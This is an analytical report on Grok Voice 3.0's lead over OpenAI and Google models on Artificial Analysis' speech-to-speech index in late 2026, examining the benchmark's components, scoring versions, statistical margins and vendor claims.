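# Grok Voice 3.0's lead over OpenAI and Google on the Artificial Analysis speech-to-speech index

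## The October 2026 result and the models compared

Grok Voice 3.0 is an AI model that holds spoken conversations. SpaceXSI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, released it on 14 October 2026, and that day it ranked first on the Speech to Speech Index, a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It scored 86.9 out of 100, which put it 3.7 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 (83.2) and 4.3 ahead of Google's Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (82.6). SpaceXSI's previous model, Grok Voice 2.0, trailed both with 81.3. SpaceXSI published these figures in *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026) and credited them to Artificial Analysis. Grok lost first place to the start-up Phonic on 29 October, but in early December it still led every OpenAI and Google model on the index.

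The index is the simple average of four scores: answers to spoken reasoning questions, success in simulated customer-service calls, the preferences of paid participants who phone two unidentified models, and the share of eligible calls from those participants in which the model correctly does what they ask.

### Speech-to-speech models and cascaded systems

A speech-to-speech model takes in spoken audio and produces spoken audio. The older way to build a voice agent is a cascaded system, in which a speech recogniser turns the caller's words into text, a text model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud.

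If a caller asks to move an appointment to Thursday, pauses, and then says Friday would be better, a cascaded system has to decide during the pause whether the caller has finished. If it wrongly decides that they have, the text model starts processing the request for Thursday. That model works from a transcript, which keeps the words but little of the hesitation in the caller's voice. If the caller interrupts while the synthesiser is playing a reply, the developer's own code has to stop the audio and work out how much of it the caller heard. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) argues that every handoff in the chain adds delay and another chance to lose timing or context.

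The case for Grok's design is much the same. LiveKit's *Introducing the Grok Voice Agent API in partnership with xAI*, which concerns an earlier Grok model, describes a single model that picks up tone as well as words, can laugh, whisper and sigh, and reliably answers in under 700 milliseconds. LiveKit is xAI's partner and OpenAI is selling its own product, so neither is a neutral judge of how badly cascaded systems do in practice. But the basic point holds without relying on either company, because delays add up when each step waits for the one before it, and a plain transcript drops most of what a voice conveys besides words.

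Cascaded systems have advantages too, since a developer can read the text at each stage and swap any one part for a better one. OpenAI seems to know that buyers value this, because GPT-Live-1 supplies transcripts and lets developers choose the text model that works behind it.

Phone calls are an obvious market because many follow a pattern, such as a booking, a refund or a change of address, that software can complete without a person. To complete one, the model makes a tool call, which is an instruction to an outside system such as a booking system. It also has to avoid long silences, which sound like a dropped line to a caller with no screen. SpaceXSI is aiming Grok Voice 3.0 at businesses that handle support and sales calls, according to *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google...* (Riley, 2026). Its showcase is Starlink, the satellite internet business of its parent company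 SpaceX, where Grok Voice answers about 20,000 customer calls a day. SpaceXSI says that roughly 70% of these calls end without a human stepping in, and that a quarter of the sales calls lead to a purchase during the call.

OpenAI offers similar evidence. The review site Yelp uses GPT-Live-1 to answer calls about reservations and food orders, and its technology chief reports better call handling than with Yelp's earlier voice system. Speak, which makes a language tutor, found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier systems that took strict turns. All of this evidence consists of sellers' figures and customers' testimonials, and the Starlink numbers include no earlier system for comparison. It therefore shows that companies use these models on real calls at scale, but little about how good the models are, which a common test is meant to measure.

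### The four models

**Grok Voice 3.0** is available to developers through SpaceXSI's Voice Agent API, which lets a business connect its own software to the model. It also runs in Tesla cars, where drivers use it to check calendars and answer email. Artificial Analysis lists it as a single entry, with no setting for how much reasoning the model does.

Coverage from 2026 uses three names for the developer of Grok Voice 3.0. SpaceX bought xAI in February, and the business became SpaceXAI in July and SpaceXSI in early October, shortly before the launch.

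Grok Voice 2.0 is probably the same model as Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0, which SpaceXAI released on 29 July 2026. Enterprise DNA's *Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 Tops the Voice AI Benchmark* gives its price as eight cents a minute, and Riley gives the same price for Grok Voice 2.0. If they are the same model, its score fell from 82.9 in July to 81.3 in October, but Artificial Analysis changed the formula in August, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse.

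**GPT-Live-1** launched on 8 July as ChatGPT's new voice mode. *OpenAI launches GPT-Live voice model series ahead of broad GPT-5.6 release* (Deutscher, 2026) explains that the old voice mode could not respond or start a web search until the user stopped speaking, whereas GPT-Live-1 is full-duplex, meaning it listens and speaks at the same time. It also regularly checks during the conversation whether to cut in, look something up or do some other task. OpenAI opened it to outside developers on 10 September.

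When a request needs careful reasoning or a tool call, GPT-Live-1 can pass it to a separate text model, the backend, and keep the conversation going in the meantime. The backend was GPT-5.5 at the July launch. Developers who use the API choose their own, which can come from another company. The October comparison used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort, so the entry reads "Astra, medium". Artificial Analysis also lists GPT-Live-1 with another OpenAI model, Sol, at low effort.

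The 83.2 is the score for a pair of models, so it doesn't apply if a business connects GPT-Live-1 to a cheaper backend. The design also combines two kinds of voice agent. One model listens and speaks, as in any speech-to-speech model, but a text model does much of the reasoning, as in a cascaded system. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the index in June, it described it as a ranking of "native" speech-to-speech models, and it evidently counts GPT-Live-1 as one.

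Google released **Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking** alongside Gemini 3.8 Live on 15 September (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*). Both can run tool calls in the background while they keep talking (Wheatley, 2026, *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning*). Google built Gemini 3.8 Live for large deployments where cost matters, and the Extended Thinking version for complicated requests that take several steps.

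凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini 3.8 Live与Extended Thinking实时对话模型* (2026), a Chinese report, gives the clearest description of the extra thinking. A model that reasons before it answers would normally leave the caller in silence, but Extended Thinking reasons while it speaks. It can open with a phrase like "let me check", continue reasoning, and then update the caller on the progress of a long background task. OpenAI handles the same problem by giving the reasoning to a second model, while Google sells Extended Thinking as a version of the voice model. The October comparison used the "High" setting.

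### Why the settings matter

The labels after the model names show reasoning effort, which controls how much work a model does before it answers. This setting can change a score by more than the gap between first and second place. GPT-Realtime-2, from an older line of OpenAI speech-to-speech models, got 96.6% of Artificial Analysis' spoken reasoning questions right at high effort and 71.8% at minimal effort, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. It took 2.33 seconds to start producing audio at high effort and 1.12 seconds at minimal effort.

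The effort setting also affects index scores. In the early December edition of Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, GPT-Realtime-2 scores 72.5 at high effort and 64.3 at minimal effort. This 8.2-point gap within one model is more than twice Grok's October lead over OpenAI. Google's older Gemini 3.1 Flash Live has nearly the same gap, with scores of 70.9 and 62.8.

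This matters for the main comparison because Google's model ran at "High" while OpenAI's ran with Astra at "medium". The leaderboard has no entry for GPT-Live-1 with Astra at a higher effort. That setup might score better, though the gain could be small if the voice model, rather than the backend, limits its performance. Medium was still a fair choice, since OpenAI used it for the customer-service results in its own announcement.

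Scores also change between releases. Blake (2026) reports in *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI* that GPT-Live-1 with Astra scored 81.5 in mid-September, behind Gemini's 82.6. By 14 October it had risen to 83.2 while Gemini remained at 82.6, which put OpenAI ahead of Google. Blake doesn't give the effort setting, and a change in it could explain some of the rise. New votes could also affect the scores, because part of the index is based on people's votes.

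### The other OpenAI and Google models

Grok Voice 3.0 ranked first in October, so every other OpenAI and Google model on the index also scored below 86.9. The table gives their scores from early December, when Artificial Analysis was using a newer version of the simulated customer-service test. These scores can be compared with each other but not with October's. Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, for example, scores 79.1 in the table.

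| Model and setting | Maker | Index score, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice 3.0 | SpaceXSI | 85.5 |
| Gemini 4 Live (High) | Google | 84.7 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | OpenAI | 83.3 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Sol, low) | OpenAI | 82.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) | Google | 79.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | Google | 76.0 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 (High) | OpenAI | 73.4 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 (High) | OpenAI | 72.5 |
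| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (High) | Google | 70.9 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | OpenAI | 68.8 |

Google began rolling out Gemini 4 Live, the closest of these models to Grok, on 2 December, after the October result (McNeal, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*). Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, the oldest Google model in the table, was introduced to developers as a preview on 26 March (Fortin and Schaeff, 2026, *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*). In June, under the index's older formula, GPT-Realtime-2 led with 77.2 and GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 72.0.

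In his launch report, Riley gives the 82.6 score to "Gemini 3.8 Live", without the words "Extended Thinking". Plain Gemini 3.8 Live is a separate, cheaper model that scored about three points lower in the December table.

### Artificial Analysis and the published comparison

Artificial Analysis tests AI models from many companies and publishes rankings of their quality, speed and price. Its speech leaderboard lists reasoning results for 45 models. Artificial Analysis launched the Speech to Speech Index on 23 June 2026, less than four months before Grok Voice 3.0 came out.

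Both SpaceXSI and Riley call the testing independent, and it is in the sense that a firm other than SpaceXSI measured the model and ranked it against competitors. The word is safest in that narrow sense, because it can also suggest that no money passes between the tester and the companies it tests, which the launch coverage doesn't establish. Riley doesn't say how Artificial Analysis makes money, or whether SpaceXSI, OpenAI or Google are among its customers. A tester can sell services to the firms it ranks and still score them honestly, as auditors are supposed to do with the companies that pay them, but readers can't judge how much pressure the tester is under without knowing who pays it.

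OpenAI led the rankings in June, Google in September and SpaceXSI in October, and then a start-up overtook all three. The rankings therefore don't obviously favour one company, but this is limited reassurance because a bias too small to change the leader would not show up in a list of leaders.

The scores in the comparison table that spread with the news came from Artificial Analysis, but SpaceXSI chose which ones to include. Its choice of rivals was reasonable, since it compared Grok with the higher-scoring versions of GPT-Live-1 and Gemini 3.8 Live, but its choice of rows favoured Grok. Below the overall score, the table lists three of the index's four components and Full Duplex Bench, a test of pauses and interruptions that had stopped counting towards the index in August. Grok leads in every row. The table omits the fourth component, τ-Voice, which simulates customer-service calls and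 on which GPT-Live-1 led Grok by 74.5% to 71.6%. SpaceXSI did name τ-Voice as part of the index in the text above the table, and Riley reported OpenAI's narrow lead on launch day.

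## Spoken reasoning questions: Big Bench Audio

Big Bench Audio is a set of 1,000 reasoning questions that Artificial Analysis plays to each model as recordings. Grok Voice 3.0 answered 98.5% of them correctly, while GPT-Live-1, with Astra at medium effort, answered 90.1%. This is the widest gap between the two models among the percentage scores in SpaceXSI's launch table. Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking scored 97.7%, and the older Grok Voice 2.0 scored 97.2%. The test makes up a quarter of the index, so the 8.4-point gap accounts for 2.1 of the 3.7 points in Grok's overall lead over GPT-Live-1.

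### How the questions work

Artificial Analysis built Big Bench Audio to test whether the simpler design of speech-to-speech models comes with weaker reasoning. According to its *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024), the questions come from Big Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks for text models. It took 250 questions from each of four tasks, avoiding tasks that depend on visual material or could become ambiguous when read aloud.

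Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* gives an example of each kind. In the "formal fallacies" category, the model hears a short argument, for instance about who is a close friend of whom, and has to say whether the conclusion follows. Navigation questions list movements and ask whether they lead back to the start. In the example, someone walks 10 steps, turns around, and walks 4 steps and then 6, which brings them back. Object counting requires addition, as in a list of nine kinds of fruit that totals 14 pieces.

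Questions in the fourth category, "web of lies", describe a chain of people who accuse or vouch for one another. In the published example, Leda is truthful, and the question is whether Gwenn is too. Alexis calls Leda a liar, so Alexis is lying. Sal calls Alexis a liar, so Sal is truthful. Phoebe vouches for Sal and Gwenn vouches for Phoebe, so both are truthful, and the answer is yes.

A listener can solve this faster by counting the accusations. Each accusation flips the answer and each vouching leaves it unchanged, so all that matters is whether the count is odd or even. Here there are two accusations, so Gwenn has the same status as Leda. This is easy for a person with a pencil and for a current text model. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) criticises the parent test because most of its problems take only a few steps and some have shortcuts.

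They also object that guessing scores too high, since 8 of the 23 original tasks have only two possible answers. The problem is worse in the audio version, where three of the four categories do ("yes" or "no", or "valid" or "invalid"). A model that guessed at random on those 750 questions and got every counting question wrong would still average 37.5%. Five models on the early December leaderboard score below that, the lowest being Kyutai's Moshi at 4.4%. These models probably fail to give a usable answer much of the time, because a model that always answered would be expected to score higher even by guessing.

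The recordings use 23 synthetic voices from highly ranked text-to-speech models. Artificial Analysis transcribed each recording, measured how many characters differed from the written question, and reviewed doubtful cases by hand, so models probably lose few points to garbled audio. Using synthetic voices to read finished text also makes the test easier than a phone call, where people hesitate and change their minds mid-sentence.

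### Scoring and its three versions

The model answers aloud, and a second AI model, the judge, compares the answer with the official one and marks it correct or incorrect. In the 2024 setup, OpenAI's Whisper software first transcribed the spoken answer. The judge also receives the original question, and its instructions allow for small transcription errors, such as a misspelled name. A flat or unpleasant voice does not lower the score.

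Two of the judge's original instructions could conflict. The judge was told to grade the first answer if a response contradicted itself, but the final answer if the response showed working first. Suppose a model says that Gwenn is lying, then considers the second accusation and concludes that she is truthful. A judge could treat this as a contradiction and mark it wrong, or as working and mark it right. This problem arises more often with responses that include spoken reasoning than with one-word replies.

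Artificial Analysis has changed the scoring twice. Version 1.0, used from December 2024 to March 2026, calculated accuracy only on the questions the model answered, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. Version 1.1 divided the number of correct answers by all 1,000 questions, so an unanswered question now counts as wrong, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. A model that answers 900 questions and gets 855 of them right would score 95% under the old rule and 85.5% under the new one. The new rule is better for a voice agent because a caller who gets no reply hasn't been helped.

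Version 1.2 followed in May 2026 and is still in use. Its updated judge and grading software more reliably find the correct final answer in a long reply, even when the reply discusses wrong alternatives first.

The May change seems to have had a small effect. The website Aigazine reported 95.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its highest reasoning setting, 70.5% for the same model at minimal, and 97.0% for Step-Audio R1.1 (Realtime), from the Chinese developer StepFun. The leaderboard now lists 96.6%, 71.3% and 97.6%. The scores rose by 0.6 to 0.8 points, about what a more lenient judge would produce, although Aigazine is a secondary source and Artificial Analysis may also have rerun the models. Grok Voice 3.0, GPT-Live-1 and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking all came out after May, and Grok Voice 2.0 apparently did too, so the October comparison probably uses a single scoring version.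 Comparisons with scores from before May are less reliable, because a shift of this size is as large as Grok's lead over Google.

### Which gaps are larger than chance

Each model would have scored slightly differently on another set of 1,000 similar questions. The usual estimate of this sampling error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For Grok Voice 3.0, that is √(0.985 × 0.015 / 1,000), or about 0.38 percentage points, and the 95% margin is roughly twice that.

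| Model | Score | Questions missed | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 98.5% | 15 | ±0.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) | 97.7% | 23 | ±0.9 |
| Grok Voice 2.0 | 97.2% | 28 | ±1.0 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 90.1% | 99 | ±1.9 |

The margin of error on the gap between two models is larger than the margin on either score, since both scores can be off. Grok Voice 3.0 and Gemini are 0.8 points apart, which is within their margin of about 1.2 points. Grok Voice 3.0 leads GPT-Live-1 by 8.4 points with a margin of 2.0, so chance is not a plausible explanation. GPT-Live-1 also trails Gemini and Grok Voice 2.0 by far more than the margin of error. Grok Voice 3.0 improved on Grok Voice 2.0 by 1.3 points, almost exactly the margin of error for that gap.

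This calculation treats the models as if each had answered its own set of questions, but they all answered the same 1,000. The comparison therefore depends on how often one model got a question right that the other got wrong. If Grok and Gemini mostly missed the same questions, a small gap would mean more. But by a standard test for paired results, the 0.8-point gap would be statistically significant only if Gemini had also missed at least 13 of the 15 questions that Grok missed. It is more sensible to call the two level. The two Grok models may well share more of their mistakes, which would make the evidence of improvement from one to the next a little stronger than this calculation suggests.

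### OpenAI's lower score

Neither OpenAI nor Artificial Analysis has explained the 90.1%. OpenAI's September announcement reports results on several other tests and leaves Big Bench Audio out.

Astra's score is odd because OpenAI's older speech-to-speech models do better. GPT-Realtime-2 gets 93.3% even at medium effort, and GPT-Realtime-2.1 gets 95.8% at high effort. The questions are probably not too hard for Astra either, since GPT-4o, a much older OpenAI model, scored 92% on a text version of the test in 2024.

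Most likely, Astra often doesn't receive the question. GPT-Live-1 chooses when to call its backend, and *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes it as passing on the harder questions. Adding up a list of fruit doesn't sound hard, so the voice model may try to do it alone, in which case the strength of the backend makes no difference.

The leaderboard fits this explanation. With Sol at low effort as its backend instead of Astra at medium, GPT-Live-1 scores 89.0%, a 1.1-point difference that is well within the error. On the simulated customer-service test, the same swap lowers its score from 74.5% to 59.3%. Artificial Analysis notes that GPT-Live-1 gets extra instructions on that test to hand reasoning and tool calls to the backend. The methodology mentions no such instructions for Big Bench Audio. So the choice of backend matters much more on the test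 where the voice model is told to use it than on the spoken questions.

That is still an inference. The customer-service test also involves long calls and tools, which may separate Astra from Sol more sharply than short puzzles do. The leaderboard gives only one figure per model, so it doesn't show whether the 99 misses were wrong answers or missing ones, or whether most came from a single category. A model that listens and talks at the same time could, for example, start replying before a long question has finished. Artificial Analysis could test the main explanation cheaply by rerunning the questions with an instruction to delegate every one.

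If the explanation is right, the 90.1% fairly measures GPT-Live-1 without special instructions but understates what the two models can do together. A business could probably recover some of the lost accuracy by adding an instruction to its own prompt, but responses would take longer and the backend would cost more.

### A test close to its ceiling

When Artificial Analysis released the test in December 2024, GPT-4o scored 66% when it heard the questions and answered aloud. It scored 74% with written questions and spoken answers, so both listening and speaking seemed to reduce its accuracy. A cascaded system built around GPT-4o was almost as accurate as GPT-4o using text alone, and Artificial Analysis recommended that design where accuracy was critical.

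For the best models that penalty has almost disappeared. Even if Grok Voice 3.0 would score 100% in writing, speech lowers its score by at most 1.5 points. The changes in scoring can't explain a rise this large, since counting unanswered questions as wrong only lowers scores and the May update seems to have added less than a point.

By early December 2026 four models were above 99%:

- Ming-3.0-audio-flash, from Ant Group: 99.8%
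- StepAudio 3 Realtime, from StepFun: 99.7%
- Phonic 1.1 (High): 99.5%
- Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus, from Alibaba Cloud: 99.2%

Grok Voice 3.0 ranked eighth out of 45 on Big Bench Audio, and GPT-Live-1 ranked twentieth. Artificial Analysis had already described the top scores as "tightly clustered" in June, when the best model on the index scored 97.1%. It said the index's other two tests were the ones that separated the leading models.

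When scores are this high, faulty questions begin to matter. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked for bad questions in several older text tests by inspecting every item that at least one of a group of models got wrong. They threw out 9 of 200 object-counting questions as poorly written and none of 200 navigation questions. If the same rate holds in the audio version, about 11 of its 250 counting questions are defective. The four leaders missed only 2 to 8 questions in the whole test, so either they gave the official answer to some defective questions or the audio set has fewer defects than the sample.

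One way to do that is to train on the answers. Artificial Analysis offers the full dataset for download, including the official answers, and the text versions of the questions are older. *LiveBench (2024)*, which introduced a test designed to limit this problem, says that text models were already near 100% on web of lies by October 2022. It also reports concerns that questions from the original Big Bench collection had leaked into GPT-4's training data, despite marker strings meant to help developers filter them out. There is no evidence that any of the voice models here trained on the test, and the puzzles are easy enough that a good model wouldn't need to. But it can't be ruled out because the test is public, which is another reason not to read much into the difference between 98.5% and 99.8%, even though it is larger than the sampling error.

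Lower in the table, the test still separates models clearly. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live drops 25 points from its high setting to its minimal one, and GPT-Realtime-2.1 drops 9. The plain version of Gemini 3.8 Live gets 91.7%, six points below Extended Thinking. Eleven Realtime v1 Max, from the voice company ElevenLabs, gets 98.8%, and its Mini version gets 75.9%. These differences can help a developer decide whether a cheaper or faster setting gives up too much reasoning. The top of the table is less useful for this, partly because StepAudio 3 Realtime takes almost nine seconds to begin its answer.

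Harder questions would widen the gaps between the leading models' scores again. Kazemi and colleagues replaced all 23 Big Bench Hard tasks with more difficult ones, and the best reasoning model they tried in early 2025 averaged 44.8%, using a type of average that gives extra weight to low scores. Models have improved a great deal since then. The bigger obstacle to a spoken version is the length of many of the new questions. One depends on a damaged table with 30 rows and 18 columns, which would be impractical to read aloud.

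## Simulated customer-service calls: τ-Voice

In τ-Voice, an AI model plays a customer who phones with a problem, such as a wrong delivery address, and the voice model has to fix it using software tools. GPT-Live-1, with Astra at medium effort, got 74.5% of these calls right, Grok Voice 3.0 got 71.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking got 68.6%. τ-Voice is the only one of the index's four components on which OpenAI's model beat Grok. That result reduces Grok's overall lead by 0.7 points, but the gap is about 8 calls in 278 and could be due to chance.

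Sierra, a company that sells AI customer-service agents, designed the test, and Artificial Analysis runs its own copy. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and includes one retail call in full.

### One call from start to finish

The customer in that call is Mei Patel. She has ordered a 1,000-piece jigsaw that may be too hard for her child, and she thinks she mistyped her address. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI text model, plays her from a written brief as polite, terse and a little forgetful. She has to raise both problems at once, and she can't remember the email address on her account. Like every caller in the test, she says "um", corrects herself and gives details only when asked. If she checks in twice and gets no reply, she hangs up.

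Speech software from ElevenLabs reads her lines, here in the voice of a young woman from Sichuan with a strong accent. The simulator then adds car horns and an idling engine to place her on a busy street. It also muffles her voice three times, cuts the sound 12 times for 150 milliseconds each, and compresses everything to telephone quality. She also sneezes, and at one point says "Give me a moment" to someone else. The tested model should carry on through both.

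The caller and the model exchange audio in slices of a fifth of a second, so they can talk over each other. The simulation doesn't have to run in real time, which gives GPT-4.1 time to decide when to interrupt.

On the other end of the call, the tested model has a policy document and tools for looking up and changing the shop's records. It must identify the caller by email, or by name and postcode, before helping with anything, and it must describe each change and get a "yes" before making it. It can change the items in a pending order only once, and after that it can't alter the order at all.

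Patel wants to deal with the jigsaw first, but under the last rule, a model that swaps it first can no longer correct the address on that order. The paper's sample solution changes the addresses before swapping the puzzle. To pass, the model has to put the new address on two orders and in Patel's profile, and swap the jigsaw for the easiest one.

Google's Gemini Live 2.5 Flash, the model in the published call, made one of the four. It first searched for an email address it had invented. After Patel spelled out her name, it found her account and offered her a 500-piece puzzle, but it fell silent when she accepted and never made the exchange. It corrected her profile, but when she asked for the new address on all her orders, it offered to change only one of the two, then said it had done so but never made the tool call. Patel thanked it and hung up after three minutes.

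That call scored zero, though a real customer might have given it a good rating, because τ-Voice checks whether the final state of the database matches the correct one. A model that makes only three of four required changes fails, however friendly it is. In some tasks, a second AI model also checks what the tested model told the caller.

### The loss from text to speech

Sierra took the tasks from an earlier test for text models, so a text model can attempt the same ones. In writing, OpenAI's GPT-5, which reasons before it replies, completed 85% of them, and GPT-4.1, which doesn't, completed 54%. Ray and colleagues compared these results with those of three voice models released between December 2025 and February 2026. The "clean" calls used American accents with no noise or interruptions, while the "realistic" calls had the kinds of difficulty in Patel's call.

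| Voice model | Clean calls | Realistic calls |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok Voice Agent | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 49% | 35% |
| Google's Gemini Live 2.5 Flash | 31% | 26% |

Even before the simulator added any noise, the best voice model scored 34 points below GPT-5. Part of that gap may come from weaker reasoning in the voice models rather than from speech itself. Running GPT-5 inside a cascaded system would help separate the two effects. The test software allows this, but Ray and colleagues left it for future work.

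On the retail tasks, adding accents alone cut Grok's score from 48% to 30% and OpenAI's from 71% to 60%, but lowered Google's by only one percentage point.

Two reviewers then looked for the first serious mistake in each of 91 failed calls. The tested model made that mistake in 77 of them. The most common kinds were logic errors (29 calls), such as changing the wrong item, and mishearings (26), often while the caller was spelling a name. Sierra calls identification the bottleneck, since a model that gets the caller's name wrong can't open the account.

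In the other 14 calls, the simulated customer caused the failure, for example by hanging up too soon. A voice model can do little about such errors, so even a perfect one would probably score below 100%. These errors may also make up a growing share of the failures as models improve.

In some ways the simulation is easier than a real call. GPT-4.1 reads a transcript of the model's replies, so unclear speech doesn't lower the model's score, although the reviewers understood the speech in all 91 calls. The simulated customers are also more patient than real ones. The test covers only English, and its accents are synthetic.

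### Which version produced the October scores

Artificial Analysis has run two versions of the test and says that their scores are not comparable.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 278 (50 airline, 114 retail, 114 telecom) | 150 (50 of each) |
| Simulated caller | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5, low reasoning effort |
| Caller voices | Seven, four with strong accents | Two |
| Runs averaged | Up to three | Three |
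| Caller contradicts its brief | No rule given | Call discarded and rerun, up to three times |

The rule about faulty callers is a clear improvement, because Ray and colleagues traced so many of the failures to the simulated customer. But version 2.0 has only two voices, so it may be less useful to buyers for judging how well a model handles accents.

The October scores almost certainly come from version 1.0, though Artificial Analysis doesn't say so. Its December leaderboard lists them in the same column as older models' scores, which haven't changed. GPT-Realtime-1.5 still has 38.8%, the figure in BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*, which covers the first results Artificial Analysis published. GPT-Realtime-2.1 still has 45.7%, as in Basenor's *Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 Hits #1* from August. A test with different tasks and a different caller would be very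 unlikely to reproduce both scores to the decimal point.

The December index seems to use version 2.0. The index is an average of four scores, so the fourth can be calculated from the other three. Grok's index score of 85.5 means its four scores total 342. Subtracting 98.5 for spoken reasoning, 94.8 for task success and about 82.6 for callers' preferences leaves roughly 66% for τ-Voice, well below 71.6%. The same calculation for GPT-Live-1 gives about 74%. Both results assume that the preference score kept its October value, as it should have under Artificial Analysis' rules. If so, OpenAI leads Grok by about 8 points on the newer version.

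### Whether the 2.9-point gap exceeds chance

The sampling-error formula used for Big Bench Audio gives much wider margins here because there are fewer tasks and the scores are further from 100%. If each model had attempted the 278 tasks once, the 95% margin would be about 5 points on each score and 7.4 points on the gap between GPT-Live-1 and Grok. Averaging three runs would narrow the margin on the gap to 4.3 points if repeated attempts at a task were independent, but the actual margin is wider because a task that is hard in one run tends to be hard in the others.

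However, both models faced the same tasks, which makes a comparison more precise. Ray and colleagues ran 114 retail tasks twice and compared the results task by task. An 8.8-point gap between GPT-4.1 in text and OpenAI's voice model was only just significant (p = 0.032). Scaling that result to 278 tasks and three runs gives a rough estimate of 4 or 5 points for the smallest significant gap.

GPT-Live-1's 2.9-point lead over Grok and Grok's 3.0-point lead over Gemini are both smaller than that, so the October test doesn't establish which model in either pair is better. GPT-Live-1's 5.9-point lead over Gemini is probably real.

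Results for each task would allow a more exact answer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau-Voice* gives them for six models, but the leaderboard gives only an overall percentage for the October models.

### GPT-Live-1's special settings

On version 2.0, GPT-Live-1 runs under different conditions from its rivals. Artificial Analysis uses Sierra's default settings for this model, which include the extra instructions to delegate to the backend and turn on "realtime generation" for the simulated caller. Artificial Analysis doesn't explain the term, but it presumably means that the caller composes its lines while the clock runs. All other models get the standard caller and only the shared instructions.

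It isn't clear how much of this applied in October. Artificial Analysis documents the settings only for version 2.0, and says that version 1.0 used the same simulated customer for every model. That seems to rule out a different customer for the 74.5% score, but the voice model may or may not have had the extra instructions.

The instructions are reasonable, since OpenAI designed GPT-Live-1 to delegate. Without them, a test might mostly measure how often the voice model fails to delegate. A business that bought both models could add the same few lines to its own prompt. But nobody wrote tailored instructions for Grok or Gemini, and either might gain a few points from them, which is as much as separated the three models.

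GPT-Live-1's scores with its other backend, Sol at low effort, suggest that the settings make a real difference. That pair scored 59.3% in the older column of the leaderboard, while its December index score implies roughly 70% to 75% on version 2.0. Grok appears to have lost about 5 points between the same two versions. The change of tasks could explain part of the pair's gain, but a gain that large would be expected if the voice model had often failed to pass work to the backend until told to.

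On balance, the instructions let the pair work as OpenAI designed it, so the result is a fair guide to what a careful developer could get. Using a different caller is harder to justify, because a business can't choose its customers the way it chooses its prompt. The change may not favour GPT-Live-1, though, since a caller with less time to think could just as easily make the calls harder.

The 15-point gap between Astra and Sol on the customer-service test seems to come from version 1.0, so it may have arisen without any instruction to delegate. The uncertainty about October therefore also weakens the evidence that such an instruction would raise GPT-Live-1's low score on Big Bench Audio.

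### Two scores for the same Grok model

xAI's *Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0* (2026) announced in April that the model of the same name had taken first place on the τ-Voice leaderboard. Doolpa's *xAI Launches grok-voice-think-fast-1.0* (2026) gives its score as 67.3%. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* also reports 67%, so xAI isn't the only source for the figure. However, Artificial Analysis gave the same model 52.1%.

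| Model | Score xAI's launch relied on | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 67.3% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 43.8% | 37.7% (High) |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 35.3% | 38.8% |

Both sets of tests used 278 tasks with GPT-4.1 as the caller. OpenAI's model scored higher in Artificial Analysis's tests, so stricter testing alone can't explain Grok's 15-point difference. That difference is also too large to be chance, since the margin of error on a gap between two single runs is about 8 points.

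No one has published an explanation for the change in scores, but the callers' voices are the most likely cause. Sierra keeps its official voices private, presumably so that developers can't tune their models to them, which is the usual reason for withholding test material. Outsiders generate substitutes, and Artificial Analysis made its own from adapted versions of Sierra's public descriptions. Two synthetic voices built from the same description won't have exactly the same accent, and accents had lowered the score of xAI's earlier model on the retail tasks by 18 points. Differences in accent would explain why Grok's score changed the most.

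A difference in voices wouldn't explain everything, because OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 also lost 11 points to accents in that experiment, yet it scored slightly higher with Artificial Analysis. The two testers may have used different model settings, or xAI may have updated the model between the runs. Sierra has also corrected many of the airline, retail and telecom tasks, and the testers may not have used the same corrections. Running one model with both sets of voices would show how much the voices matter, but outsiders can't do that while Sierra keeps its set private.

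Tracking Grok's progress therefore requires scores from a single tester. In Artificial Analysis' runs, Grok rose from 52.1% with Think Fast 1.0 to 56.5% with Think Fast 2.0 and then to 71.6% in October, a gain of almost 20 points. Comparing that last score with xAI's 67.3% from April would show a gain of only about 4 points.

SpaceXSI's launch figures for Grok Voice 2.0 imply a τ-Voice score of about 56%, which matches Think Fast 2.0's score and is further evidence that the two are the same model.

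### The claim of a "new record"

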